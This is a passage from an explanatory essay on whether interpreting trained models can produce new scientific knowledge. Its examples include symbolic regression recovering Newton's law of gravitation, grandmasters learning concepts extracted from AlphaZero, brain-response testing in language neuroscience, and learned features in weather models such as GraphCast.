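The first equation is Newton's second law, and the condition after it is his third law, that two bodies push or pull each other equally in opposite directions. The researchers fixed the Sun's mass at 1 and fitted the other masses during training, along with the network's weights. They also rotated the solar system at random during training so that the network wouldn't favor any direction.

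After training, they took the part that calculates f and searched for a formula that gave the same results, a method called symbolic regression. The search scored each candidate by

score = reduction in error / increase in complexity,

compared with the next simpler formula. For example, if two more symbols reduce the error from 0.40 to 0.10, the score is 0.15. If another two reduce it only to 0.09, the score is 0.005, and the extra symbols are probably not worth having.

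The best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers used it to estimate the masses again, the results were almost exactly right. It also predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network it came from. A formula helps with discovery because it doesn't depend on the network, so astronomers can test it on a distant galaxy, where the network would be useless.

Unlike the network built by Lemos and colleagues, the transformer in the orbit experiments by Vafa and colleagues did not yield Newton's law. A likely reason is that Lemos and colleagues designed one part of their network to act as a force and knew where to look for the law. They say that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. Their experiment shows that a network can fill in a missing law when scientists already have most of the rest of the theory.

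The data also made Newton's law easier to find, because it was already built into them, much as the equations of a physics-based weather model are built into ERA5. The data came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which supplies positions that astronomers calculate by fitting equations of motion, including gravity, to measurements. Having the law in the data does little harm in the case of gravity, because centuries of other evidence support it, but it would be a serious problem when looking for an unknown law.

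### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A better candidate for new knowledge comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that people didn't already have.

They assumed that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction v in its activation vectors. To find one, they solved

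minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + ... + |vₙ|, subject to the concept's constraints.

The sum favours directions with few non-zero entries. The constraints come from chess positions or sequences of moves. Sequences mattered because the researchers wanted concepts that lead to a plan, so they used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its neural network.

They then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's vectors for positions from its own games with its vectors for positions from human games. Suppose the vectors for human games all have zero as their third entry, while a concept has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Directions from human games can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, so the concept contains something new. The second filter tested whether another AI program could learn the concept and use it to solve a task.

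Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, they chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside, where the attack is already under way, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

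This is stronger evidence of new knowledge than a feature with a plausible name, because people learned something they could use. But the study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier performance, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The novelty test is also imperfect, because it measures how AlphaZero represents human games, and a grandmaster may know ideas that rarely appear in them.

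Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual chess principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, whereas AlphaZero does not.

The result may not transfer easily to weather, because link uncertainty is very low in chess. AlphaZero learned from the actual rules of the game, whereas GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of the atmosphere. Anyone can also test a chess plan against a strong opponent, but nobody can rerun last winter with less sea ice to test a claim about the weather.

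### Checking an explanation on the target

Language neuroscience offers a way to test an explanation on the target system itself. Researchers can use language models to predict how parts of the brain respond to speech or text, but an accurate prediction doesn't explain what a given part responds to. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience* (2024) describes a method with three steps:

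1. Turn the predictive model for one part of the brain into a short verbal explanation, such as "responds to descriptions of food".
2. Have a language model write new passages that fit the explanation.
3. Measure whether that part of the brain responds to them as the explanation predicts.

The third step matters most because it is an independent test of an explanation that came from a model. Success would be evidence that descriptions of food affect the response, but it would not show that this part of the brain responds only to them.

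Biologists could do something similar with proteins. MacMillan and Ouellette cite studies in which models trained on protein sequences had learned biologically meaningful concepts. Suppose one feature is active at a known type of binding site in hundreds of proteins, and also in a protein whose database entry mentions no such site. The entry may be incomplete, or the feature may be wrong. Settling the question would take a laboratory experiment rather than another look at the model. Confirming the missing site would add a modest piece of new knowledge, since biologists already know what a binding site is.

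### What have researchers claimed for the weather?

So far, the clearest findings inside weather models are phenomena that meteorologists already knew about, such as cyclones, atmospheric rivers and the tropical rain belt. This was partly deliberate, because researchers needed existing maps and storm records to check the features. The sea-ice result goes a little further, but MacMillan and Ouellette do not claim to have discovered anything about ice.

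Beylich and colleagues raise the possibility that the models contain a new representation of atmospheric physics. The free-energy hypothesis of Craig and colleagues describes how a model gets from its input to its forecast. Even if experiments confirmed it, it might not apply to the atmosphere, because the 16 layers of GraphCast do not correspond to successive moments in the weather. To show that it does apply, meteorologists would have to use observations to calculate the quantity that the layers minimise, then use that quantity to predict something that existing theory does not.

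Hybrid models, in which a neural network adds corrections to physical equations, may be an easier place to look for new physics. Like the force in the solar-system experiment, the network's output has a known physical meaning, such as a change in temperature per hour. MacMillan and Ouellette note that the learned part of one hybrid model showed some signs of being interpretable. Researchers could search for a formula that reproduces the network's corrections and compare it with the formulas meteorologists now use for clouds and turbulence.

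They would still need to test the formula against the atmosphere. The network might have learned a correction that compensates for a fault elsewhere in the same model, and the formula would then describe that fault. The formula would be more credible if it also improved a different physics-based model, or agreed with aircraft measurements that weren't used in training.

### And for language?

Claims about what language models can teach us about human language are mostly claims about what is possible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that the models provide how-possibly explanations of human language but not yet how-actually ones. A model that learns to handle a construction shows one way a learner could do so. The case is stronger when models with different designs and training data behave alike, because the result is then less likely to be peculiar to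 one model.

The paper draws on a standard that Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011. A model explains a phenomenon only if it describes, at least in part, the mechanism that produces it, and the parts of the model have to correspond to parts of that mechanism. By this standard, a feature for plural nouns in Llama would help explain human grammar only if something in speakers does the same job. The paper suggests that the original standard may be too strict, because it seems to require a fairly direct correspondence between parts.

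Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, are more favourable. They consider language models good scientific models of certain aspects of language because the models can capture its modal structure, roughly what is and isn't possible in it. This is compatible with the more cautious view, since a model may accurately capture what is possible in a language without showing how speakers produce sentences.

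The most promising lead in the linguistic work is that Pythia handles gaps differently for persons and things. People may do the same, which is a useful hypothesis to get from a model, but psychologists would still have to test it.

### What if the knowledge fits no human concept?

Researchers can recognise a feature for sea ice because they already have the concept and a record of where the ice was. They would have neither for a feature that represents something unknown, so the most original things a model has learned may be the ones they discard as uninterpretable.

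*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) points out that translating a model's output into scientific concepts can require theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to help explain. This is most likely in exploratory research, where little theory guides the experiments. Better tools for displaying features would not help much, because researchers would still lack knowledge of the subject.

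*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) contains a simple example. A network learned to describe motion under gravity with two variables of its own choice. Neither was distance or velocity. Each was a mixture of the two, such as

h₁ = r + v, h₂ = r − v,

where r is distance and v is velocity, in suitable units. Someone who saw only h₁ and h₂ might find them meaningless. But they contain the same information, because r = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2. If h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 2, the distance is 3 and the velocity is 1. The strangeness is only a matter of which variables the network happened to use.

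The researchers could identify these mixtures because they already knew about distance and velocity and could check the variables against them. With an unfamiliar system, they would not have known which quantities to check for. A non-linear mixture of hundreds of quantities would be far harder to recognise, even if each quantity were familiar.

Schut and colleagues think interpretability has concentrated too much on knowledge that humans and machines share. Their chess experiment shows that people, or at least experts, can learn some of the knowledge that only machines have. However, they selected concepts that another program could learn, so the experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans would be unable to learn. The players also learned from examples, without needing a definition of each concept. That is enough to play better chess, but a scientist usually needs to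 state an idea so that others can test it.

People can also acquire new concepts. Meteorologists use a quantity called potential vorticity, which combines the rotation of the air with the way temperature changes with height. It has no counterpart in everyday experience, but forecasters learned to use it because it lets them follow a parcel of air for days. The parcel's potential vorticity stays almost the same as it moves, unless heating or friction changes it.

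A strange feature inside GraphCast could become part of scientific theory in the same way. Researchers would first need a formula for it in terms of quantities that instruments can measure. They could then check whether it behaves simply in the real atmosphere, for example by staying constant or by always changing before a storm intensifies. If no formula shorter than the network itself exists, forecasters may still benefit from the feature as a better instrument, much as they benefit from GraphCast now, but it will not give them a better theory.
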